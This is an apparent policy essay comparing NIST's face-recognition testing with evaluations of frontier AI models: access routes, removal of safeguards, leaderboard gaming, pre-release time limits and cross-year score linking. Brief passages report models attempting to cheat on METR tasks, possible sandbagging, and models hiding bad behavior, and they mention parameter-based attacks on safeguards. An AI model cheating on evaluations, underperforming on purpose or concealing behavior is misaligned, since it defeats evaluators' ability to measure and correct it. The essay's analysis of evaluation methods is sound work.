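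These rules are close to FRTE's, but they would exclude any system built on a commercial model that the company won't hand over. NIST therefore lets approved systems connect to hosted models through addresses that it selects, and gives OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as possible examples. NIST supplies the passwords and blocks all other connections. The container stays on NIST's servers, but any test material it sends to a hosted model leaves them.

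API access means using a model by sending requests to the company's servers. Suppose an evaluator sends a chemistry question. The company's system may first run the question through a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It may then choose which of several models should answer, a step known as routing, and may add instructions that the evaluator never sees. A second filter may check the model's answer. The evaluator gets back some text and usually the name of a model.

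When a request is refused, the evaluator often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. A poor answer may have come from a cheaper model. The score describes the whole service on the day of the test, and the company can change any part of it without sending out a new file.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports a large shift of this kind. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Two tests of "GPT-4" three months apart could therefore give very different results. The drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, because some of it came from the later version's weaker response to a request to reason step by step. Many companies now let customers choose a dated version of a model, which removes much of this problem, but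 the evaluator still has to trust that the filters and hidden instructions around it haven't changed.

The company can promise by contract to delete the questions it receives and not to train on them, but the evaluator cannot easily check whether it does.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests reasoning, divides its questions according to this risk. In the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test, each question shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize publishes some of the questions. It uses a semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs. Those questions are hidden from the public, but they have passed through other companies' servers, so ARC Prize doesn't consider them fully secret. It uses a fully private set for the final ranking in a contest where entrants submit code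 that runs without internet access. FRTE's photographs are comparable to the fully private set.

ARC-AGI-2 has a semi-private set and a fully private set, each with 120 questions of similar difficulty. If a system did far better on the semi-private set, that would be reason to suspect that the questions in that set had leaked. This check doesn't work for closed commercial models, which need it most. ARC Prize can't run them on the fully private questions without sending those questions to the company, which would make the questions only semi-private.

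### Agreements that reduce a model's safeguards

CAISI's agreements with companies solve a different problem, which is that the safeguards on public APIs hide what the model can do. Suppose a model can answer 400 of 600 chemistry questions correctly, and a filter blocks half of the questions at random. An evaluator who counts blocked questions as wrong will record about 200 correct answers, or 33% instead of 67%. Somebody who gets around the filter would have access to the model that scores 67%.

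In its May 2026 announcement, NIST says that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards so it can evaluate national security risks thoroughly. Under the original 2024 agreements, NIST planned to work with the British institute to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements.

Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards to measure the model's knowledge, and a version with safeguards to measure how much of that knowledge an ordinary user can get. FRTE doesn't need this distinction, because a face recognition company has no reason to limit what its software can do.

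Even with reduced-safeguard access, CAISI has to trust the company a great deal. The company decides how to remove the safeguards, and some may be trained into the model, which makes them harder to remove than a separate filter. CAISI also has to trust that the model it tests before release is the one the public will get, since developers can keep training a model after the government has tested it. The agreements also cover testing after release, so CAISI can repeat its tests on the public version, but it then has to deal with that version's filters.

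The questions normally still go to the company's servers. The agreements allow testing in a classified environment, which could prevent this if the government controlled the computers. NIST doesn't say in its announcement who would run them.

### Running open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so an evaluator can download it and run it on its own machines. This is the closest equivalent to an FRTE submission, because the evaluator doesn't have to send its questions to the developer, the version is a fixed file, and no hidden filter or router sits between the evaluator and the model. It is better than an FRTE submission in one respect, which is that the evaluator can look inside the model and retrain it. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. It later evaluated GLM-5.2, which the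 Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16.

But large models need a lot of specialized hardware, and CAISI has looked for companies to supply it. According to Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, NIST published a notice in February 2026 asking which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. The host would have to set up newly released models quickly, expand capacity rapidly and run the models accurately, and it should not retain data from the tests. NIST expected to award a contract by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June.

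Using a contractor brings back some of the problems of a hosted model. The contractor receives the questions, which explains the rule against retaining data. It may also run the model differently from how the developer does. Hosts often store a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, which can reduce accuracy, and they can format the input incorrectly. An evaluator could then mistake the host's errors for the model's.

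NIST's validation package solves this problem for face recognition by requiring the output on NIST's computers to match the developer's exactly. An exact match is harder to get from language models, which usually choose each word partly at random. Even with the random choice switched off, small differences in arithmetic between machines can change a long answer. A host and a developer can still run the same few hundred questions and check whether the scores are close, but this will miss a small loss of accuracy.

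NIST's AITE program will have to choose between these arrangements as it grows. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST offers to test any model that fits its interface and follows its rules. The only model in the launch results is open source, but in its road map, NIST (2026) says it eventually wants to evaluate leading industry models too. For a closed model, NIST will need either a copy from the company or permission from its data providers to send their unpublished data to the company's servers.

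### Testing without sharing the questions or the model

CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined aims to let an evaluator test a closed model without either side giving up its secrets. OpenMined writes open-source software for computing on data that belongs to someone else. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the work will use PySyft, OpenMined's main software. PySyft lets researchers analyze data without seeing it or getting a copy, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication.

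In a typical PySyft arrangement, the data stays on its owner's server. A researcher sends the owner a program for the analysis, and the owner reviews it, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. A hospital could answer a question about its patients this way without releasing any records. Testing a closed AI model is harder because it involves two owners. The evaluator wants to protect the questions and the developer wants to protect the model, but the model has to run on the questions to produce answers.

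One solution is to use a processor that can run a program in a protected area, called a secure enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip also issues a signed report with a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The evaluator and the developer would first agree on a test program that feeds questions to the model and releases only the score. Each side would check the fingerprint to confirm that the enclave was running that program. The developer would then send the model, and the evaluator the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave could open them. The evaluator would get a score without seeing the model or showing the developer the questions. A fingerprint of the model's parameters would also let the evaluator confirm that a later test used the same version.

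This would reproduce most of what makes FRTE work, but it has weaknesses. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the test program. If the program releases only a score, the evaluator can't read the wrong answers to see whether the model or the question was at fault. That matters because experts have made many mistakes in writing difficult test questions. Releasing the answers would solve that, but a developer might worry about what else they reveal. Tests in which a model uses the internet or other software are also hard to run in an enclave.

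The agreement with OpenMined is for research, not for a service that CAISI already uses. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and good practice, and gives effects on the workforce and productivity as examples of what to measure. Google DeepMind's pilot of double-blind testing has a similar aim, so at least one large developer is interested in the approach.

The routes compare as follows, with an FRTE submission in the first row.

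| Route | Who sees the questions | Who holds the model | Is the version fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRTE submission | NIST | The developer, and NIST as a compiled program | Yes |
| Public API | The evaluator and the company | The company | Only if the company keeps it fixed |
| API under agreement, with safeguards reduced | The evaluator and usually the company | The company | For the test, if the company keeps its word; it may change before release |
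| Open weights on the evaluator's machines | The evaluator | Anyone who downloads it | Yes |
| Open weights on a contractor's machines | The evaluator and the contractor | Anyone who downloads it | Yes, if the contractor runs the file unaltered |
| Secure hardware or cryptography | The evaluator | The company, with an encrypted copy in the enclave | Yes, and both sides can check |

### Whether sending questions is enough

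Even a perfectly stable API with no filters would show an evaluator only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that serious auditors also need white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters and internal calculations, and the freedom to train it further. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

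Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's parameters helps auditors find failures. An auditor with the parameters can calculate how a small change to a prompt would alter the model's output, and use this to search directly for prompts that defeat the safeguards, while an outside tester has to rely on trial and error. The auditor can also train the model further. A company may have trained a model to refuse questions about weapons without removing the knowledge, and a little more training can bring the answers back. Casper and colleagues also point out that querying a whole system makes it hard to study its parts separately, and that inside information helps auditors decide where to look.

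Buyers find FRTE's results useful without any of this. A police department wants to know how often the software will make mistakes, and it will run the software much as NIST did, on similar photographs, so NIST can answer by counting errors over millions of pairs. Frontier model evaluators often want to know the worst that a determined and skilled person could get out of a model, and counting ordinary cases doesn't answer that, however many there are.

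Black-box tests can show that a model is dangerous far more convincingly than they can show that it is safe. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has shown, without needing the parameters, that its safeguards can fail. If two weeks of attempts produce nothing, the tester has learned much less, because somebody with better tools might succeed. Removing the safeguards, as companies do for CAISI, narrows this gap because the evaluator no longer has to defeat them, but querying still can't rule out abilities that only further training would bring out.

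Companies have good reasons not to hand over a model's parameters. The parameters are the product, and anyone who copies them can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the company can't recall the copy. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's parameters, including stolen passwords, physical break-ins and bribed employees. Each additional organization with a copy gives an attacker more people and computers to target. Details of training methods are also valuable to competitors.

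NIST has held companies' secret software for years under a promise of confidentiality, but the stakes would be higher if CAISI held frontier models. A stolen face recognition algorithm would mostly hurt the company that made it, while a stolen frontier model with strong cyberattack skills could hurt many other people. A version without safeguards would be the most attractive one to steal.

This is a strong argument against sending copies of the parameters to every evaluator, but a weaker one against white-box testing. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to test without moving the files. A company could extend its API so that approved auditors can run internal measurements or further training on the company's servers. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. Because the company would still hold the model and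 know what the auditors were doing, these arrangements protect the parameters better than the test questions.

Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors state what access they had, since readers need this to interpret a result. In the May 2026 announcement, NIST reports that developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, but does not mention access to the parameters or permission to train the models further.

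## Limits on submissions and the pace of model releases

NIST lets a developer submit one algorithm per track every four calendar months, counting from its last submission, and can change this limit at any time. The program's home page, *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), lists verification and search as separate tracks, so a company can enter both in the same month. NIST evaluates submissions in the order they arrive and posts results for each track as they are ready. For example, it updated the verification results on July 16, 2025, and the search results the next day.

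Without a limit on submissions, a developer could keep adjusting its algorithm based on its scores on NIST's hidden photographs, and after enough rounds the algorithm would fit them better than other photographs. With three submissions a year, a developer gets too little feedback for this to work well. The limit also stops one company from filling the queue.

When NIST suspends testing, all developers have to wait, since no one else has the photographs needed to run the tests. According to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, NIST suspended its face and iris tests from August until September 8, 2025, to update its computers and add new datasets. Its fingerprint tests have had gaps too. In *Timing CPU and End of Year Timeline*, Fiumara (2022) warned developers that NIST might wait until the new year to start evaluating anything that arrived after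 December 16. A delay of a few weeks does little harm when a police department will use the software for years.

### How repeated entry raises a score

A company can also gain from entering many times without learning anything from the results, because every score contains some luck. Suppose a model can answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind, and an evaluator tests it on 500 of them. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured score and the true one, is

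$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}}\approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2 percentage points. Now suppose the company enters ten variants, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and publishes only the best result. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average score 1.54 standard errors too high. The company will report about 73%, although none of its variants is better than 70%.

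Real variants of one model are not independent. They share most of their training and answer the same questions, so if the 500 questions happen to suit one variant, they will probably suit the others. Luck that raises all the scores together gives the company nothing extra to choose from. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected gain from picking the best of $n$ is

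$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain.

| Variants entered | Expected gain, independent variants | Expected gain, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |

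Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, because a company can get lucky on questions it has never seen. An evaluator can publish every result, so that readers see the failures too, or retest the top scorer on new questions. NIST publishes every result, since developers can't withdraw once they have submitted their software.

Luck also matters less in NIST's face recognition tests than in a language model test with a few hundred questions, because NIST's tests are much larger. If an algorithm fails to match 0.5% of a million same-person pairs, and the pairs are independent, the standard error is about 0.007 percentage points. Picking the best of ten equal algorithms would then lower the reported error rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. So NIST's limit on submissions mainly prevents developers from adjusting their software to the test.

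### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/400}}.$$

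A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected their own sample from the site to look for models under false names. They found that some companies were testing several unreleased variants at once and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

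To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Identical copies can differ this much because different people vote on them. Two copies would get much closer scores on a fixed set of questions, so chance affects Arena scores more than scores on an ordinary test.

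Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of entering more variants, but their figures conflict. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new people vote on the released model. It also points out that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margins of error.

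LMArena is probably right that the 100-point figure is far too high. But even LMArena's figure of 11 points could move a model past a rival or two in a crowded part of the table, where four models were within 17 points of each other. The gain is also largest just after release, when a new model gets the most attention. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than 10 variants at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

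The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and let any developer test as many variants as the site can handle. The researchers found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be true, since a rule open to everyone can still mostly help companies with dozens of variants to test.

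Testing private variants also gives developers data. When the researchers went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about real votes. NIST, by contrast, returns no photographs to face recognition companies, however often they submit.

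Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. NIST already has stricter versions of both rules.

### Four months against seven weeks

NIST's limit would be hard to apply to frontier models because companies replace them so quickly. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held it for about seven weeks, so the lead would typically change twice during a four-month wait.

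OpenAI's releases in 2026 show the difficulty. An outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5 in early April. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol in late June and released the model on July 9, according to Forkast (2026). By the end of September it had released Astra. If OpenAI had been limited to one submission every four months and had submitted GPT-5.5 in April, it could not have submitted GPT-5.6 Sol until August, a month after the model's general release. Astra would then have had to wait until December.

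A buyer of face recognition software can wait for the next report, but a government office checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the answer before release. The office therefore has to test every important model whenever the company finishes it.

### How long evaluators get before release

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations of the most serious risks. That includes designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analyzing the results. Those four weeks are more than half the time a typical leading model keeps its lead.

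Outside evaluators often get less time. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, says evaluators often have 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra. It scaled back its plans to fit, then got four days.

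In April 2026, SecureBio (2026) had eight days to test two versions of GPT-5.5. It ran its question sets and several tests that required the model to use software tools, and three biologists spent about 22 hours talking to the model. On a test of practical virology, the model outscored every human expert who had taken it. But SecureBio did not systematically test whether people could get around the model's safeguards, and said it was therefore unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

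The nonprofit METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025. Even so, METR assessed only a few dangers and did not examine misuse or whether the model's goals matched its developer's.

More time would not have solved every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It got about 11 hours when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it considers neither figure reliable. METR also says it needs deep access to the company's internal systems to find out whether newer models are simply getting better at hiding bad behavior. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's comment on an earlier OpenAI model, o3, that its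 setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately done badly.

Information on how much time governments get is harder to find. NIST did not say in its May 2026 announcement how many days CAISI has with a model, and the AI Security Institute does not seem to publish a figure either. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or between one and two a month since the office opened. The June 2026 executive order allows 30 days for the most advanced cyber models, which is close to the EU figure.

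### Ways to test faster

Evaluators could save time by having permanent access instead of waiting for an invitation. According to NPR, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement. Evaluators already inside a company can adapt their tests while it is still training the model, but they have to rerun those tests on the final version. The arrangement is too new to show how much time it saves.

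Another option is to test earlier, which gives more warning, but the final model may differ from the version tested. In its GPT-5 report, METR argues that developers should ideally evaluate dangers before or during training, because some harms, such as theft of the model, could occur before its public release. SecureBio saw several checkpoints, or saved versions, of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for the checkpoint that OpenAI described as representative of the one it would launch.

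Automated test suites can make the final check quicker. According to NIST, CAISI had published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests for public comment by February 2026. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which was enough time to run its question sets but not to attack the safeguards systematically. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol came after the runs, when it had to decide which successes were real. These cases suggest that automation helps most with tests that need little interpretation. The French evaluation institute INESIA advises evaluators who are short of time to first work out which results would affect a decision, according to the AI Security Institute's summary of its paper.

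All of these methods give the company frequent feedback, which NIST's four-month rule prevents. A company that sees its score on every checkpoint can keep the one with the highest score, which may be partly luck, or gradually tune the model to the test. An evaluator can test often and still limit what the developer learns. SecureBio reports only overall scores, so developers can't tell which tasks to work on, and it doesn't give them the answers. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that nobody outside sees, and checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest. A government evaluator could go further and withhold all scores from the company until after release, except when it finds a danger that needs fixing.

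### When an updated model needs a new test

Companies also change models after release, so someone has to decide when the old results stop applying. FRTE treats each new file as a new algorithm with a new number, and the old results apply only to the old file. But a hosted model can change while its name stays the same.

Even the version in a published ranking may not be the one people can use. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, writes that the Llama 4 model that did well on Chatbot Arena was not the one Meta released to the public. LMArena argues that private testing helps companies find their best models, but this benefits users only if the company releases the model it tested.

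The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* uses "model" in two ways. When a company assesses a model's risks, the word covers every version that contributes to those risks, including the most advanced version, that same version with few or no safeguards, and any widely used version. When a company compares two models, each version counts separately.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new version is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new version to cause serious harm, or know of any change in its design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new version must also score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmark tests, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.

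The benchmark condition is the weakest. If two models each answer 500 questions and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so a real improvement of 3 points can easily look like no change. Under the code, companies should allow a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors, but they decide how wide.

The code does keep a long series of small improvements from going unexamined. A reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. An update that skipped the assessment can't serve as the reference for the next one, so companies have to measure the accumulated change against a model that qualifies.

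Changes to a model's safeguards need a different test from changes to its abilities. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters while SecureBio measured what GPT-5.6 Sol knew. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards and found that the model answered 99% of harmless requests and refused 66% of high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models. If OpenAI later changed only the filters, the measurements of what the model knew would still hold, but testers would have to measure the refusal rate again.

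## Comparing models across years

A government office that tests successive releases will also want to know how fast they are improving. A later product may score higher than an earlier one because it is better or because its test was easier. NIST can rule out an easier test because it gives both products the same one.

### NIST's repeated tests

NIST tested one-to-one verification on the same collection of visa photographs in 2002, 2006 and 2010. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) reports that the best algorithm failed to match 20% of same-person pairs in 2002, 2.6% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010.

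All three figures are for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. If that rate weren't fixed, a company could reduce its false non-match rate just by lowering its threshold. NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm, because each company's similarity scores have their own scale. It finds the threshold at which the algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 different-person pairs, then counts the same-person pairs that score below it.

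Reused photographs become outdated. The visa pictures date from about 1996 to 2001, and the process for taking them has improved since. The 0.3% error rate is therefore good evidence of progress since 2002, but a weaker guide to what a consulate's error rate would have been in 2010.

For one-to-many search, NIST used mugshots of 1.6 million people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes an exact repeat of the test that NIST had reported in 2014. NIST rebuilt the 2014 image set from the larger police collection it came from and ran the same searches with algorithms submitted in 2018. The best algorithm from October 2013, by the Japanese company NEC, had failed to rank the right person first in 2,043 of 50,000 searches. Microsoft's June 2018 algorithm succeeded in 1,929 of those 2,043.

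| What counts as a miss | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right person is not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
| The right person is not in the first 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| The right person's score is below a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

At the strict threshold in the last row, only 1 in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database returns anybody. Over those 56 months, the miss rate halved about every 13 months in the first row but only about every 21 months in the last. In Route Fifty, Grother and Brian Martin of IDEMIA, a company that sells face recognition, both said the technology was improving at the speed of Moore's law or faster. Either row supports them, since Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

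NIST's press release (2018) gives a simpler summary of this history, in which 5% of searches failed in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The repeat test confirms the figures for 2014 and 2018, but the 2010 figure is harder to confirm. Grother, Quinn and Phillips wrote at the time that the best algorithm ranked the right person first in about 92% of searches, a miss rate of 8%, and in the top 50 in 97%. NIST doesn't specify which measure its 5% refers to. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka say that NEC cut its misses by a factor of 1.4 between 2010 and 2013, which would put its 2010 miss rate at about 5.7% if NIST measured it in the same way as the 4.1%.

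The uncertainty about 2010 doesn't change the main finding. NIST's *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve* reports that the four groups that entered both the 2010 and 2013 tests reduced their error rates by 10% to almost 30%. Over the next five years, error rates fell by about 95%. Companies had replaced their older methods with convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning that learns from many example images which features to look for.

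Developers may have adjusted their algorithms to NIST's test. NIST gave them technical feedback after the February 2018 round, and by June most had halved their error rates. Some of that gain may be specific to mugshots, though a police department would still benefit from it.

### When a face recognition test becomes too easy

By 2018 the best algorithms were making about as few mistakes as the labels on the photographs allowed. Grother and colleagues looked at 600 searches of a newer mugshot set in which at least one of the two leading algorithms had failed to put the right person in the first 50 results. In about 15% of these, the two pictures clearly showed different people recorded as the same person. In another 30%, one picture was of a tattoo containing a face. No algorithm could get these right, so the miss rate could not fall below about 0.18%. Microsoft's algorithm had already reached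 0.18% on the easiest version of the test.

Labeling errors also inflated the false match rates. At a strict threshold, about 46% of the apparent false matches that NIST inspected were two pictures of one person under two identities, so the actual false match rate was about half the reported rate. NIST did not correct the 2018 results. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports that NIST later removed images that should not have been in the test sets, which lowered the miss rates of all algorithms. If a buyer compares miss rates from before and after that change, some of the apparent improvement will come from the cleaner test sets.

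NIST can make the test harder without changing the task, and the harder settings produce enough errors to separate good algorithms long after the standard test has stopped doing so. It can search among more people. The best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.27% of searches with 640,000 people in the database and in 0.45% with 12 million. NIST can also require a strict threshold, which gave three of the leading algorithms miss rates between 10.7% and 15.8% in the database of 12 million. Finally, it can use older pictures. Microsoft's algorithm missed 0.32% of people after two years and 1.6% after 18.

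When NIST brings in new photographs, it runs the same algorithms on the old and new sets to link them. When it did this in 2018 with new mugshots, the miss rate was about twice as high on the new set at most thresholds. Both sets came from the same police collection, but NIST had prepared the older one with a face detector from around 2009 and dropped any picture in which the detector found no face, which removed many badly exposed photographs. Comparing a 2013 algorithm on the old set with a 2018 algorithm on the new one would have understated the progress.

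"Twice as hard" is only an average. On the old set, an algorithm from the Russian company NtechLab failed to rank the right person first in 0.6% of searches, and one from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology failed in 1.4%. On the new set, NtechLab's rate doubled to 1.2%, while Neurotechnology's fell to 0.8%. Multiplying both old rates by the same factor would have ranked the two algorithms in the wrong order.

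### Why tests of frontier models wear out faster

FrontierMath's Tier 4, the hardest group of problems in Epoch AI's mathematics test, became saturated in about 14 months, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, it also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

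Epoch's corrections between the two dates can't explain the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved three problems and had been wrongly marked down for correct answers to all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 15 out of 43, or 35%.

NIST can make its test harder by adding people to the database, but Epoch can't make the same 43 problems harder. It has to commission new ones from mathematicians, and scores on those won't be directly comparable with scores on the old ones. Epoch's test also has far fewer items. Each Tier 4 problem is worth 2.3 percentage points, whereas NIST could measure the difference between miss rates of 0.23% and 0.15% because it had 50,000 searches.

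Keeping an old test in use also increases the risk of contamination. An evaluator could instead run old models on the new test, but companies withdraw old models, and an evaluator without a copy can no longer run them. NIST can rerun old face recognition algorithms because it has the submitted files. An evaluator can also still run a 2024 open-weight model on a test written in 2026.

The abilities that people want to measure in AI models have also changed, whereas face recognition companies have worked on the same task since the 1990s. In 2023, evaluators mostly wanted to know whether a chatbot could answer exam questions. By 2026, they also wanted to know whether a model could work for hours with software tools. A test that covers only exam questions would still give scores comparable across years, but it would miss much of the change in what models can do.

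### Linking an old test to a new one

Exam boards have a similar problem, because they replace their questions regularly and still want this year's marks to mean the same as last year's. One solution comes from item response theory, a set of statistical models that treat the chance of a right answer as depending on both the person and the question. In the simplest version, with one parameter for each question, the chance is

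$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}.$$

If a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance. Turning the formula around gives

$$\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on an old test and 30% on a new one, and that all the questions within a test are equally difficult. Its ability is then $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ above the difficulty of the old test and $\ln(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$, or 0.85 below, that of the new one. The new test is therefore 2.23 units harder. A later model scores 60% on the new test, so its ability is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ above the difficulty of the new test and $0.41+2.23=2.64$ above that of the old one. The formula predicts that the later model would score

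$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.64}}\approx 93\%$$

on the old test, which nobody has to run.

The prediction is reliable only if the first model, which took both tests, was not trained on their questions. If the old questions had leaked into its training data and it would have scored 70% on the old test without the leak, the two tests are closer in difficulty than they seem, and the later model's predicted score drops from 93% to 89%.

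Faulty questions cause a different error. If 10% of the old questions have wrong answer keys, no model can score above 90%, so the predicted 93% is impossible. The first model, which scored 80%, solved 89% of the sound questions. Redoing the calculation with 89% predicts that the later model will solve 97% of the sound questions, or 87% of the whole test. In both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, more than 10% of the questions were faulty.

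The formula also assumes that the two tests measure the same ability. If the old test covers chemistry facts and the new one covers planning experiments with software tools, a later model might improve only at using the tools. It would score 60% on the new test and still get 80% on the old one. This is probably the formula's most serious weakness for frontier models, because companies often train them for particular skills. The same problem can occur even with two sets of mugshots, as the results for NtechLab and Neurotechnology show.

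Even if every assumption holds, small tests give imprecise predictions. With 100 questions in each test, the 95% range around the predicted score of 93% runs from about 87% to 97%. The later model might therefore get anywhere from about 3% to 13% of the old questions wrong, a fourfold difference.

An evaluator can reduce most of these problems by running many models on both tests. This gives a more precise estimate of the difference in difficulty between the tests, and it exposes a contaminated model, whose score on the old test will be higher than its score on the new one would predict. If the models rank differently on the two tests, the evaluator knows that a single measure of ability doesn't fit the results. NIST had more than 100 algorithms for its comparison of the two mugshot sets. An evaluator of frontier models usually has only a few from each company, and has to run them all before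 the companies withdraw them.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is an attempt to build a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. METR collects software tasks and finds out how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on them and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is like the one in item response theory, with the length of the task in place of its difficulty:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

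$t$ is the time a person needs to complete the task, $\beta$ describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In METR's table of January 2026, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days over the whole series, which goes back to models from 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

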